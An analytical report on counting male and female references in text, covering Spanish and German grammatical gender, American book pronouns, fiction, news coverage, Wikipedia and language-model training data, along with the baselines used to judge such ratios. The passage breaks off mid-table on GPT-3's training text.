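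Grammatical gender and the difference in counting methods probably both help explain why the Spanish count found ten times as many words as the English one. Some of the extra words are nouns like "amigo", whose English equivalents have no gender. Others are first names and titles, which the method counts in Spanish but the BOLD list leaves out in English. A member of parliament who opens a speech with "señor Presidente" adds two male words to the Spanish count, while the English "Mr. President" adds none.

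Derner and colleagues say that the two methods are not directly comparable and offer the English results "as a contextual backdrop, not for direct analytical comparison". They attribute the higher Spanish ratios partly to grammatical gender and to the convention of using masculine forms by default. The warning is right, and it also limits what the Spanish figures can show by themselves. If translation can create or remove most of a 4:1 ratio, the ratio doesn't mean that the text discusses four men for every woman.

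Muller and colleagues provide a comparison in which the method changes less, because they counted translations of the same short noun list in each language. They also warn against comparing gender shares across languages, since the lists aren't fully parallel and the shares depend on how many words each language uses. Turning the shares back into counts removes the second problem. In their Wikipedia-based sentences, which translators had put into Spanish from English, the shares correspond to these totals:

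| Language | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 28 | about 15 | 0.54:1 |
| Spanish | about 28 | about 54 | 1.93:1 |

The number of feminine nouns stayed the same, but the number of masculine nouns more than tripled, partly because Spanish "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents" and "abuelos" can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents". Muller and colleagues put such words in both the masculine class and the unspecified one. A sentence about somebody's "abuelos" adds one to the masculine total and nothing to the feminine, even if the word refers to a grandmother and a grandfather. French has separate words for fathers ("pères") and parents ("parents"), and its count for the same sentences was nearly even, at about 24 masculine nouns and 22 feminine.

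Translators can also add a gender that the English sentence doesn't specify. In a news headline that Muller and colleagues examined, a shark injures a "13-year-old". The Spanish version has "un niño de 13 años", a 13-year-old boy. The translator may have known from the article that the child was a boy, in which case the Spanish count is more accurate.

### Words with one gender for everyone

Some nouns, which linguists call epicene, keep the same grammatical gender whoever they refer to. In Spanish, "persona" (person) and "víctima" (victim) are feminine even when they refer to a man, and "individuo" (individual) is masculine even when it refers to a woman. Derner and colleagues count these nouns by their grammatical gender and acknowledge this as a limitation. They describe them as a small share, 5.8%, of all the Spanish words for people.

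Epicene words affect the ratio more than their number suggests because most of them fall on its smaller side. Of the 350 epicene words, the model counted 258 (73.7%) as feminine. The eight Spanish samples together contain only 1,078 feminine words for people, so nearly a quarter of the supposed references to women are words such as "personas" and "gente" (people), which don't indicate a person's gender. Only about 2% of the masculine words are epicene. The ratio of masculine to feminine words across the eight samples is 4.6:1 with epicene words included and 5.9:1 without them.

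Leaving these words out seems the better choice, since nobody who writes "las personas" means to single out women. Some evidence suggests that readers don't take the masculine ones as male either. In German-language experiments, Bross and Kurz (2024) found that people interpreted masculine nouns with no feminine counterpart, such as "Gast" (guest), "rather generically". If Spanish readers do the same with "individuo", it doesn't belong in the male total.

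### Whether a generic masculine counts as male

Generic masculines are a larger problem. Derner and colleagues count the Spanish "doctores" (doctors) as male even when it means a mixed group. They justify this by arguing that the convention itself contributes to the underrepresentation of women. They add that naming both genders, as in "doctoras y doctores", is now the preferred and standard form.

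Their evidence for a new standard is a set of UN Women guidelines, which can't show what people actually write. This report has no comparable count for Spanish, but such recommendations have had little effect in German newspapers and magazines. *Of stars and colons* (Ochs and Rüdiger, 2025) searched them for 131 nouns for people and found that masculine forms still dominated, while forms that name or include both genders remained rare.

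On the opposing view, a masculine noun for a mixed group refers to women as much as to men, so counting it as male is a mistake. Trutkowski and Weiß argue in *Zeugen gesucht!* ("Witnesses wanted!") that German masculine nouns commonly have a "non-male" generic meaning. They draw on current usage and the history of the language to distinguish a noun's grammatical gender from the gender in its meaning.

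How much this disagreement affects a ratio depends on how common generic uses are. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, had two people read German press articles and label every use of 21 nouns, such as "Lehrer" (teacher) and "Bürger" (citizen). The readers agreed on 6,195 uses, of which 4,902 were masculine and 1,293 feminine. Only 1,780 of the masculine ones referred specifically to men. The ratio then depends on what a researcher does with the other 3,122:

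| Treatment of generic masculines | Male | Female | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as male | 4,902 | 1,293 | 3.8:1 |
| Leave out | 1,780 | 1,293 | 1.4:1 |
| Split evenly between men and women | 3,341 | 2,854 | 1.2:1 |

These figures don't carry over directly to Spanish. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues chose nouns that were common in both their masculine and feminine forms, and the Spanish method also counts names and titles, which usually refer to particular people. Generic uses probably make up a smaller share of the Spanish total. But the German counts show that a grammatical convention can account for most of a ratio near 4:1.

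A single correction for all nouns wouldn't work. "Präsident" (president) and "Mitarbeiter" (employee) both had about 6.5 masculine uses for every feminine one. Nearly all the masculine uses of "Präsident" referred to actual men, so its ratio of specific references was still 6.3:1. For "Mitarbeiter", 90% of the masculine uses were generic. Without those, the articles referred to 51 male employees or groups of male employees and 82 female ones, so the ratio dropped to 0.6:1.

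The form of the word doesn't show which use a writer intended. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, reported that software could not yet make the distinction, so they used human readers. A language model might be able to, but Derner and colleagues asked theirs only for grammatical gender. They also gave it one sentence at a time, and the answer may come later in the text. In one example Müller-Spitzer and colleagues used to train their readers, police arrest two suspected "Terroristen", a masculine plural that could include a woman, and a later sentence mentions that the two are brothers.

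### Whom readers picture

Another argument for counting generic masculines as male is that readers tend to understand them as referring to men. In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues showed people a sentence about a group, such as spies coming out of a room, followed by a sentence that mentioned some of the men or some of the women in the group, and asked whether it was a sensible continuation. English readers relied on stereotypes about the role. In French and German, where the group noun was a masculine plural, readers leaned toward men whatever the stereotype. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, these readers took longer to accept a continuation about women even when the group was made up of beauticians or dressmakers.

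Other methods have given similar results. Storme and Delaloye Saillen (2024) describe a 2008 study by Brauer and Landry in which French readers were more likely to think of men as possible prime ministers after reading the masculine "candidats" than after a more explicit alternative. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2017 French survey that asked people to name a celebrity. Respondents named women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording.

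Critics object that Gygax and colleagues tested only definite plurals, such as "the spies". The linguist Gisela Zifonun considers indefinite phrases, such as "foreigners in Germany", more typical. The press articles give this objection some support, because Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found generic masculines in indefinite phrases more often than chance would predict. However, they also cite a 2022 experiment by Körner and colleagues that still found a male bias in phrases with "all", such as "all swimmers".

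The claim that stereotypes make no difference has held up less well. In *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, a later German experiment by Bröder and Rosar, participants supplied a first name for a person described only by a role, such as a hairdresser who goes jogging on Mondays. They were more likely to consider women when the noun was plural or the role was stereotypically female, such as cat owner. They were less likely to imagine a woman for words like "Programmierer" (programmer), especially in the singular. Men were more likely than women to interpret masculine nouns as referring only to men.

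A generic masculine often seems to make readers of French and German think of men more readily than women, by an amount that varies with the noun and the sentence. This weakens the claim that the form is neutral. It doesn't show that "los doctores" (the doctors) has the same effect as "los hombres" (the men), and giving each of them one male point in a count assumes that it does. These experiments also don't cover Spanish. They are about what readers think of, and a phrase that refers to a mixed group still does so even if it makes readers think of men. A ratio that counts generic masculines as male is best read as a measure of how often a text uses masculine forms for people.

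### Generic masculines in what models write

Language models also follow this convention. Doyen and Todirascu filtered out requests about particular people and sent the remaining French instructions to six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. A generic masculine appeared in 27.57% of replies to instructions without one, and in 78.55% of replies to instructions with one. Many of the replies to instructions without one didn't mention people. Among those that did, roughly 69% to 76% used a generic masculine, with no significant difference between the models and French text written by humans.

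A user's wording can change how many masculine forms a model uses, and so can an instruction from the company that runs it. In *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026), Schmidt and Hess gave a small Mistral model 150 German prompts and used a second model to label the gendered forms in its answers. By default, 12% of the answers used neutral or inclusive forms. When they told the model to avoid the generic masculine, the share rose to 42%. Someone who measured bias by counting masculine nouns would see a large drop, although the text still refers to the same employees when the neutral "Mitarbeitende" replaces "Mitarbeiter".

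Image generators usually have to show an engineer as a man or a woman. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) asked two generators for pictures of people in science and technology jobs, using the German generic masculine, a German form that names both genders, and English. Naming both genders reduced the surplus of men but didn't remove it. Men were also overrepresented with English prompts, where most job titles have no gender, so German grammar can't be the only cause. Rinner (2025), describing a separate study for the Technical University of Munich, reports that the generic masculine produced the strongest biases and that neutral forms helped only slightly.

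## What counts of books, news, encyclopedias and training data have found

Men outnumber women in most of the collections researchers have counted, usually by between 1.2:1 and 5:1. The studies count different things, including pronouns in books, words describing characters in novels, people in news stories and biographies in an encyclopedia, so their ratios are hard to compare with one another. The ratios are better suited to tracking one kind of text over time, because a method that misses a third of the references to women in 1950 will probably miss about a third in 1960 too, and the error cancels out. The comparison fails if the collection itself changes, for example because a library starts buying fewer novels.

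### Pronouns in American books

In *Male and Female Pronoun Use in U.S. Books Reflects Women's Status, 1900–2008*, Twenge, Campbell and Gentile (2012) counted pronouns in 1,182,400 American books from Google Books, a database of scanned books from libraries and publishers. They divided the total for "he", "him", "his" and "himself" by the total for "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". They also tracked each total as a share of all words.

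| Period | Male-to-female ratio | Male pronouns as a share of words | Female pronouns as a share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | steady at about 3.5:1 | falling | falling |
| 1946–1967 | rising to about 4.5:1 | falling | falling faster |
| 1968–2008 | falling to about 2:1 | falling | rising |

Twenge and colleagues interpret the ratio as a reflection of women's status. It was lower in years when women earned more of the country's doctorates (a correlation of −0.89), married later (−0.91) and were more likely to be in the labor force (−0.67). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because doctorates, marriage ages and the ratio all moved steadily in one direction for decades after 1968, and any two series that do this will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The researchers had also predicted that the ratio would fall from 1900 to 1945, when women's status rose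 by most of the same measures, but it didn't. They acknowledge that their data can't show what caused what.

Some of the fall after 1968 may come from the decline of the generic "he". Suppose a driving manual from 1960 contains 45 male pronouns and 10 female ones, and 15 of the male ones refer to a person of either sex, as in "the driver should check his mirrors". Changing those 15 to "his or her" in a later edition lowers the ratio from 4.5:1 to 1.8:1, and changing them to "their" lowers it to 3:1. Neither change adds a woman to the manual. Twenge and colleagues list the generic "he" among the possible reasons for a high ratio but didn't measure how often it occurred.

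In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) compared 336 works of science fiction with 700 general novels, mostly from the twentieth century. They used three language models to label the sense of each sampled use of "man" or "men", and removed the uses that meant humankind. They then hid the remaining words one at a time and had another model, RoBERTa, predict each one. In general fiction, it predicted a masculine term for a hidden "woman" 16.8% of the time and a feminine term for a hidden "man" 8.2% of the time. The figures for science fiction were 17.2% and 9.5%.

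This experiment can't show how often novels mention women, because the researchers drew the same number of sentences for each word. RoBERTa's guesses also depend on its training text, as the researchers acknowledge. But their labeling step could help interpret the Google Books counts. If a model labeled a sample of "he" from each decade, researchers could estimate how much of the fall from 4.5:1 came from writers giving up the generic "he".

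### When the mix of books changes

Twenge and colleagues assumed that any bias in which books Google had scanned wasn't related to pronoun use in a way that changed over the years. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) give a reason to doubt this. Scientific texts take up a growing share of the corpus, and both "he" and "she" are more common in fiction than in the rest of the collection. Some of any apparent change in how books treat gender could therefore come from a change in the mix of books in the corpus.

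An invented library with two genres shows how this works. Its fiction has 30 male and 20 female pronouns per 1,000 words, a ratio of 1.5:1. Its nonfiction has 8 male and 2 female, a ratio of 4:1. If w is fiction's share of all the words, the ratio for the whole library is

(30w + 8(1 − w)) / (20w + 2(1 − w)).

At first, fiction makes up 30% of the words. The other rows change one or two things about the library:

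| Library | Male per 1,000 words | Female per 1,000 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% fiction | 14.6 | 7.4 | 1.97:1 |
| 10% fiction, same writing | 10.2 | 3.8 | 2.68:1 |
| 10% fiction, fewer male pronouns in both genres | 9.1 | 3.8 | 2.39:1 |
| The first library plus as many words of chemistry with no pronouns | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.97:1 |

In the second row, the ratio rises by more than a third, although every author writes as before. The total is even more misleading as social history in the third row, where the ratio falls from 1.5:1 to 1.4:1 within fiction and from 4:1 to 3.5:1 within nonfiction, yet the library's ratio is still higher than at the start. Adding the chemistry books halves the frequency of both pronouns but doesn't change the ratio, because texts without gendered words don't affect it.

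These patterns resemble parts of the record for American books. From 1900 to 1945, male and female pronouns both became rarer while the ratio stayed the same, as would happen if the share of scientific text grew. From 1946 to 1967, both became rarer and the ratio rose, as happens in the invented library when the share of fiction shrinks. After 1968, male pronouns became rarer while female ones became more common, and the ratio fell to 2:1. This fall is harder than the earlier rise to attribute to a changing mix of books, because fiction has more of both pronouns, so a shift between fiction and nonfiction alone would move both frequencies in the same direction. It would take a change in how people wrote, or a more complicated change in the mix, such as fewer military histories and more romance novels.

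One remedy is to calculate a ratio for each genre and combine the ratios in fixed proportions, which requires knowing each book's genre. With fiction held at 30%, the writing in the third row gives a ratio of 1.80:1, down from 1.97:1, which matches the change within each genre. Another remedy is to choose a narrower collection. Pechenick and colleagues found that only the second version of Google's English fiction set largely escaped the growth of scientific text. A third is to repeat the count in another collection. In Slate's *Research Suggests Google Books Isn't as Helpful as Some Believed* (2015), the literary scholar Ted Underwood said he didn't think Google Books was a bad corpus for studying cultural change, but that "you'd need more than one corpus for that".

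### Men and women in fiction

*The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) draws mainly on a collection of 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from academic libraries and mostly published between 1780 and 2007. A program called BookNLP identified the characters and assigned each a gender from names and titles such as "Lady". It then collected the verbs for what the characters did, the adjectives that described them and the nouns they possessed, such as "spirits" in "her spirits". The researchers then calculated what share of these words described women. They left out first-person narrators because "I" doesn't show gender.

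The program missed a slightly larger share of the women than of the men, and its male labels were wrong slightly more often than its female ones. Together, these error rates imply that its male-to-female ratio is about 7% too high. Its accuracy hardly changed after the eighteenth century, so this error can't explain a trend in the ratio since then.

Women's share of the description fell from the middle of the nineteenth century to the early 1960s and turned upward around 1970. Over roughly the same period, from 1850 to 1950, the share of fiction titles by women dropped from about half to about a quarter. Women receive a quarter to a third of the description in books by men, while the split is much closer to even in books by women. A smaller share of books by women would lower women's share of the description even if no individual author changed.

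A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. If women receive 30% of the description in men's books and 48% in women's books, and women write half of the fiction, the average is 39%, a male-to-female ratio of about 1.6:1. If women write a quarter, the average is 34.5%, or 1.9:1. But Underwood and colleagues also found a smaller decline in women's share of description within men's books and within women's books. They suggest that domestic novels may have given way to Westerns, detective stories and adventures, which would be another change in the mix of books.

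To check whether library purchasing had produced the result, they compared it with a separately built collection of novels and found broadly the same pattern for characters. For authors, they sampled four years of listings in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*. Only 56% of the fiction in this sample was in their main digital library, but women's share of authorship fell in the sample too, if anything more steeply. These checks provide much better evidence than a single large corpus could.

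The decline in fiction continued while the pronoun ratio for all American books stayed flat. Women's share of books outside fiction grew for much of that time, which may have offset the change in novels. Underwood and colleagues suggest that some women stopped writing novels because other careers had opened up to them. If so, an improvement in women's position could have helped raise the ratio in fiction, which is the opposite of how Twenge and colleagues read the ratio.

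For more than a century, novels gave women less space but also stereotyped them less, describing them in terms less distinct from those used for men. Underwood and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a character was male or female from the words used to describe them, after removing obvious clues such as "boyhood". Each test used 800 men and 800 women, so the surplus of men in the novels couldn't affect the result. The model's accuracy fell from about 76% in the mid-nineteenth century to about 66% by the early twenty-first.

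The gap between male and female authors was almost absent from the Wattpad stories that Fast and colleagues counted, which had an overall ratio of 1.24:1. Genre mattered much more. The ratios for the site's 20 genres ran from 0.97:1 in fantasy to 1.45:1 in fan fiction, which borrows its characters from existing works, and five genres had slightly more female pronouns than male ones. Fan fiction makes up more than a third of the stories. Weighting each genre by its number of stories gives about 1.25:1 for the whole site and about 1.15:1 without fan fiction, so leaving it out removes about two-fifths of the surplus of male pronouns.

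### People in the news

The Global Media Monitoring Project counts people instead of words, so each person counts once per story, however many pronouns the writer uses. Every five years since 1995, volunteers around the world have recorded who appears in the news on a single day. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers 6 May 2025, when volunteers in 94 countries recorded 58,563 people in 30,049 stories. Women made up 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in newspapers, radio and television, a male-to-female ratio of 2.8:1. On news websites they made up 29%, or 2.4:1.

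The figure for print and broadcast news was 17% in 1995, or 4.9:1. It reached 24% in 2010 and has barely moved since. The topics differ widely:

| Topic in print and broadcast news | Women, 1995 | Women, 2025 | Male-to-female ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 7% | 22% | 3.5:1 |
| Economy | 10% | 25% | 3.0:1 |
| Social and legal | 19% | 27% | 2.7:1 |
| Science and health | 27% | 36% | 1.8:1 |
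| Sports | not separate | 15% | 5.7:1 |
| Celebrity, arts and media | not separate | 43% | 1.3:1 |

Women's share rose in all four topics with figures for both years, so the long-term increase can't come only from coverage shifting from one topic to another. Shorter-term changes are harder to interpret. Through 2020, the project put sports in the same category as celebrities, arts and media. On websites, women rose from 26% of the people in this category in 2015 to 33% in 2020. When the project separated the two in 2025, women made up 14% of the people in online sports news and 54% of those in online celebrity, arts and media news. If those shares had been the same in 2015 and 2020, the whole increase could have come from sports shrinking from 70% of the people in the category to a little over half.

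Human coders can also record the role each person plays in a story. In 2025, women were 42% of the people who spoke from personal experience in print and broadcast news, but only 23% of the experts. Women were 29% of the people in stories by female reporters and 24% in stories by male reporters. If women had written every story and that 29% had held, there would still have been about 2.4 men for every woman.

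A single day is a small sample of the news. According to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings*, the election of a new pope was the major story of the day in many countries, and only men can vote or be elected. The global figure also depends on which countries take part. Women were about 40% of the people in North American news but 19% in Asia and in the Middle East. The 94 countries in the 2025 round are a little over half of those that have ever contributed. A change of one or two percentage points between rounds could come from the day's events or from which countries took part.

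Continuous monitoring reduces the first of these problems. Informed Opinions' *Gender Gap Tracker*, built with Simon Fraser University, uses software to identify who speaks in articles from major Canadian news outlets. Women and gender-diverse people account for less than a third of the voices. Poynter (2021) reports that women's share of quotes rose after the start of the pandemic and held at around 30% through 2021, or about 2.3 men for each woman. It stayed near that level during a federal election in which all the major party leaders were men. It reached 32% on days such as International Women's Day, so a count taken only on that day would have overstated women's usual share.

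Results for television in the same country are very different. Pehlivan (2025), in *OCanada-TVNews*, measured speaking time in about 1,000 hours of Canadian news video and found 539 hours of female voices and 461 of male ones. Without presenters, the totals were nearly equal, at 349 hours for women and 358 for men. These results are compatible with the Gender Gap Tracker's, because a woman who speaks for ten minutes counts for more in a measure of time than a man quoted for ten seconds. The hours may also include reporters, whom a count of sources leaves out. The male-to-female ratio for Canadian news is therefore about 2.3:1 or 1:1, depending on the medium and the unit.

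### Wikipedia and early training datasets

English Wikipedia had almost 400,000 biographies of women in June 2024. They made up about 20% of all its biographies, up from about 17% in April 2017. These percentages don't give the ratio of male to female pronouns in the encyclopedia, because an article about a queen, for example, also mentions her father, husband and ministers.

Women's share of biographies depends partly on which articles editors keep. Francesca Tripodi's 2021 study found that 41% of the biographies editors nominated for deletion in April 2017 were about women. This suggests that editors question women's importance more readily, but volunteers had also been adding many new articles about women, and new articles may attract more nominations. In 2016, Wagner and colleagues found that the women with biographies were slightly more notable than the men, which is also consistent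 with editors holding women to a higher standard. Both findings concern how the imbalance arises, which can't be inferred from the 4:1 ratio.

Researchers who built language software began publishing similar counts in the late 2010s. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues reported that about 80% of the entities headed by a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes were male, a ratio of 4:1. OntoNotes is a collection of news, conversation and web text in which people marked which words refer to the same person or thing. Developers used it to train software to work out, for example, whom "she" refers to. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues counted about 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones, a ratio of 3.3:1, in the One Billion Word corpus, the training text for an early language model called ELMo.

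The One Billion Word corpus consists of news, and its ratio is almost the same as the one Derner and colleagues found in English WMT-News samples with a longer word list. Later models were trained on much broader collections, such as the data for Llama 2, where about 1.8 documents contained "he" for each one that contained "she". The Llama 2 figure is a count of documents instead of words, and the text is not mainly news. These differences could account for the whole drop in the ratio, even if newspapers mentioned women no more often than before, so the figures don't show that training text became more balanced between 2019 and 2023.

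## What a ratio is compared with and what it leaves out

A ratio of 2:1 or 4:1 is a bias only if the text should have had a different ratio. Derner and colleagues compare their ratios with the population, but other baselines are just as easy to defend, and the same text can underrepresent women by one baseline and overrepresent them by another.

### Four baselines for one parliament

Suppose a newspaper reports on a parliament with 200 members, 60 of whom are women. Over a year, its reports contain 1,000 references to members, 750 to men and 250 to women, a male-to-female ratio of 3:1. Women make up 51% of the country's population, and women members gave 20% of the speeches in the debates the newspaper covered. The newspaper's ratio can be divided by the male-to-female ratio in a baseline, such as seats, population or speeches. A result above 1 means the newspaper mentions men too often by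 that standard, and a result below 1 means it mentions women too often.

| Baseline | Women's share | Baseline ratio | Paper's ratio ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 1:1 | 3.0 |
| Population | 51% | 0.96:1 | 3.1 |
| Members of parliament | 30% | 2.33:1 | 1.29 |
| Speeches in the debates covered | 20% | 4:1 | 0.75 |

The paper mentions men about three times too often relative to women, whether the standard is parity or population share, which hardly differ here. Compared with the membership, it has a mild surplus of men, and replacing 50 references to men with references to women would remove it. Women's share of the references is larger than their share of the speeches in the debates.

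The membership is the right baseline for finding out whether reporters overlook female members. Judging reporters against the population would be unfair, because they didn't choose the members and would have to mention each woman 2.3 times as often as each man to reach 1:1.

Narrower baselines, such as women's share of the speeches in a parliament, leave out any bias in the events being reported. If the speaker of the parliament rarely calls on women, women give fewer speeches, and a newspaper that reports the debates in exact proportion matches the baseline. That match doesn't show whether women have a voice in politics.

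A perfectly accurate record of this parliament is biased under Derner and colleagues' definition. The definition is reasonable for someone choosing training text who wants a model to write about men and women equally often, since accurate records can still teach a model to write mostly about men. But bias in this sense doesn't show that the people who wrote the records did anything wrong.

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) compared real training text with two baselines. They searched for mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model, and counted the male and female words within 50 words on either side of each mention. Of these words, 56.4% were male and 43.6% female, a ratio of 1.29:1, while the American population has slightly more women than men.

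Hansen and colleagues also compared the words near each disease with the demographics of the people who have it. By that standard, female words were too common near HIV/AIDS and too rare near rheumatoid arthritis, and neither error is visible in the overall ratio of 1.29:1. One of the 18 diseases is prostate cancer, for which a population baseline makes no sense. The patient baseline isn't perfect either, because a "she" near the name of a disease may refer to the doctor. They conclude that there is no clear "ideal distribution" for such mentions, and warn that matching the population could make small groups such as Pacific Islanders, who are 0.19% of Americans, even harder to find in what a model writes.

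### What writers bother to mention

Comparing the ratio in a text with the ratio among the people who took part in events assumes that writers report things about as often as they happen. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the difference between how often things happen and how often they are reported "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed". Americans had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

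Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this. People leave out what their readers already know, so they mention when a man has one leg but not when he has two. They also prefer to write about what interests them. A program that treats text as an accurate description of the world can reach badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, an early attempt to give a computer common sense, concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

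Reporting bias can affect a male-to-female ratio in two ways. It influences who is mentioned, since a newspaper covers a minister's day and not a cleaner's. It also influences whether a writer states a person's gender. English writers can easily leave out the "female" in "female engineer", but they usually need "he" or "she" when they refer back to somebody.

Counts of racial terms can differ widely from population shares. In RedPajama, 45.7% of the racial terms near mentions of diseases referred to Black people, who are 12% of Americans, and 37.7% referred to white people, who are 58%. Hansen and colleagues say that part of the surplus of references to Black people may come from "black" used as a color. They also point to a "white default", in which writers assume that a patient is white and mention race only when the patient isn't. They don't take the surplus as a sign of favoritism toward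 Black patients.

Meta suggested a similar explanation for the surplus of "female" over "male" in Llama 2's training data, but didn't test it. Three of its researchers later came close to doing so. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, start from an experiment in which people never called a single yellow banana "the yellow banana" but almost always called a blue one "the blue banana". If gender works the same way, writers should mention it when it is unusual for the job. Ju and colleagues counted how often words such as "male" and "female" modified 37 job nouns in 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. They took women's share of each job, p, from American labor statistics and measured how lopsided the job was as

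1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This score is 0 for a job split evenly and 1 for a job that only one gender does. A job that is 90% female and a job that is 90% male both get 0.53.

Writers didn't mention gender noticeably more often for jobs dominated by one gender. The correlation between a job's gender imbalance and mentions of gender was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with a higher share of women, with a correlation of about 0.5. Both "female nurse" and "male nurse" were common relative to plain "nurse", while "carpenter" mostly appeared without either word. This pattern was much weaker on Wikipedia. Ju and colleagues suggest that people see jobs dominated by women as more gendered in general.

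The first result is weaker evidence against the banana theory than it seems. Even if every writer mentioned gender only for exceptions, mentions would be rare for a job that is 97% male, because there are few exceptions. A better test is whether writers label female carpenters as female more often than female nurses. Ju and colleagues estimate that they label female carpenters less often. But a text that only says "carpenter" doesn't reveal the person's gender, so this estimate assumes that the workers people discuss on Reddit have the same mix of genders as the American workforce.

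Ju and colleagues also read samples from Reddit. The vast majority of the samples about jobs dominated by women were derogatory or sexually explicit, yet each "female nurse" in them adds to the count of female identity terms.

A model doesn't necessarily correct for reporting bias in its training text. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi) found that language models estimated the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned things better than raw counts did, but exaggerated the plausibility of very rare things.

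### What equal counts can hide

Equal numbers of men and women can still fit a stereotype, as in a text about five male doctors and five female nurses. Example sentences in linguistics journals show how common such stereotyping can be in real writing. Linguists use short sentences such as "John ate the meal" to illustrate points of grammar. For *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences*, Kotek, Dockum and colleagues collected 30,591 examples published in three leading journals between 1997 and 2018. Student coders labeled the gender and role of each person in them, apart from "I" and "you". They found 12,006 references to men, 5,670 to women and 7,409 to people of no clear gender, such as "the students".

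The male-to-female ratio was 2.1:1. Linguists invent most of these sentences, so the ratio doesn't have to reflect real events or the makeup of a workforce. That makes a 1:1 ratio easier to defend as a baseline here than for almost any other kind of text.

Kotek and colleagues also counted what the men and women were doing. The last column of this table shows what would happen if linguists evened out the totals by adding women in the same kinds of sentences as before:

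| | Men | Women | Ratio | Ratio with equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 12,006 | 5,670 | 2.1:1 | 1:1 |
| Subject of the sentence | 8,976 | 3,769 | 2.4:1 | 1.1:1 |
| Has an occupation | 450 | 164 | 2.7:1 | 1.3:1 |
| In a violent sentence | 462 | 97 | 4.8:1 | 2.2:1 |
| In a romantic or sexual sentence | 202 | 201 | 1:1 | 0.5:1 |
| Kinship term, such as "wife" | 310 | 410 | 0.8:1 | 0.4:1 |

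Even if the overall ratio were one to one, the sentences would still describe women as somebody's relative nearly three times as often as men, and men would still appear in scenes of violence more than twice as often as women.

The romantic and sexual sentences needed no adjustment because they had 202 men and 201 women. But 76% of the men were subjects, compared with 59% of the women, so women were more often the objects. In the violent sentences, men were the subject 331 times and women 67 times. About 70% of each gender were subjects, so men were the usual victims as well as the usual perpetrators.

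Some expected stereotypes didn't appear. In sentences about books and other intellectual activities, the ratio was 673 to 330, almost the same as for all references. The difference in how often men and women were grammatical subjects was also modest, at 83% for men and 78% for women. The overall ratio of 2.1:1 doesn't show which patterns are strong and which are weak or missing. A researcher could find this out by calculating a separate ratio for each role, as in the table, but this takes people or software that can read the sentences.

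### When "people" means men

A text can also treat men as the normal case without using a male word. "The villagers fled with their wives and children" treats the villagers as men, although it contains one female word and no male ones.

Researchers look for this habit with word embeddings, which represent each word as a row of numbers. They compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their rows, which is close to 1 for words that appear in nearly the same contexts and close to 0 for words that don't. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) uses embeddings in which "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead".

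These embeddings came from more than 630 billion words of web pages. Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "individual" and "humanity", with lists of words for men and for women. On average, the words for people were 0.017 closer to the words for men than to the words for women. That difference is small on a scale up to 1, but medium-sized relative to how much the scores vary (0.465 standard deviations). The result was similar without "he" and "man", so generic uses of those two words can't explain it.

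Bailey and colleagues also looked at words for character traits. Words for women appeared in contexts more like those of stereotypically female traits than stereotypically male ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits the idea that writers treat men as people in general and women as a special kind. Bailey and colleagues argue that simple counts can't test this idea, since the generic "he" also adds to the male total.

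*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to a whole vocabulary. In one widely used set of embeddings, 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words were closer to words for men than to words for women, as were 65% of the 10,000 most frequent and 55% of the 100,000 most frequent. The words closest to the words for men included many about engineering, sports and violence, while those closest to the words for women included sexual terms, slurs, and words about appearance and kitchens.

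Caliskan and colleagues read the 77% as evidence that everyday language treats men as the default. Word frequency could explain at least part of it. Embeddings can reflect how common a word is as well as what it means, and "he" is more common than "she". Frequent words might be closer to "he" partly because they are all frequent, which would also explain why the male lead shrinks as rarer words are included. If so, the 77% partly repeats what the male-to-female ratio already showed. Frequency explains the themes less easily, because there is no obvious reason it would place words about kitchens near women and words about sports near men.

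### Who writes and who appears

Some researchers ask who wrote a model's training text instead of whom it mentions. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI had published only an outline of this text, so they had to find a stand-in for each part:

| Part of the training text | Weight | Share by women | Source of the estimate |
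|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Patent owners, Wikipedia editors and journalists |
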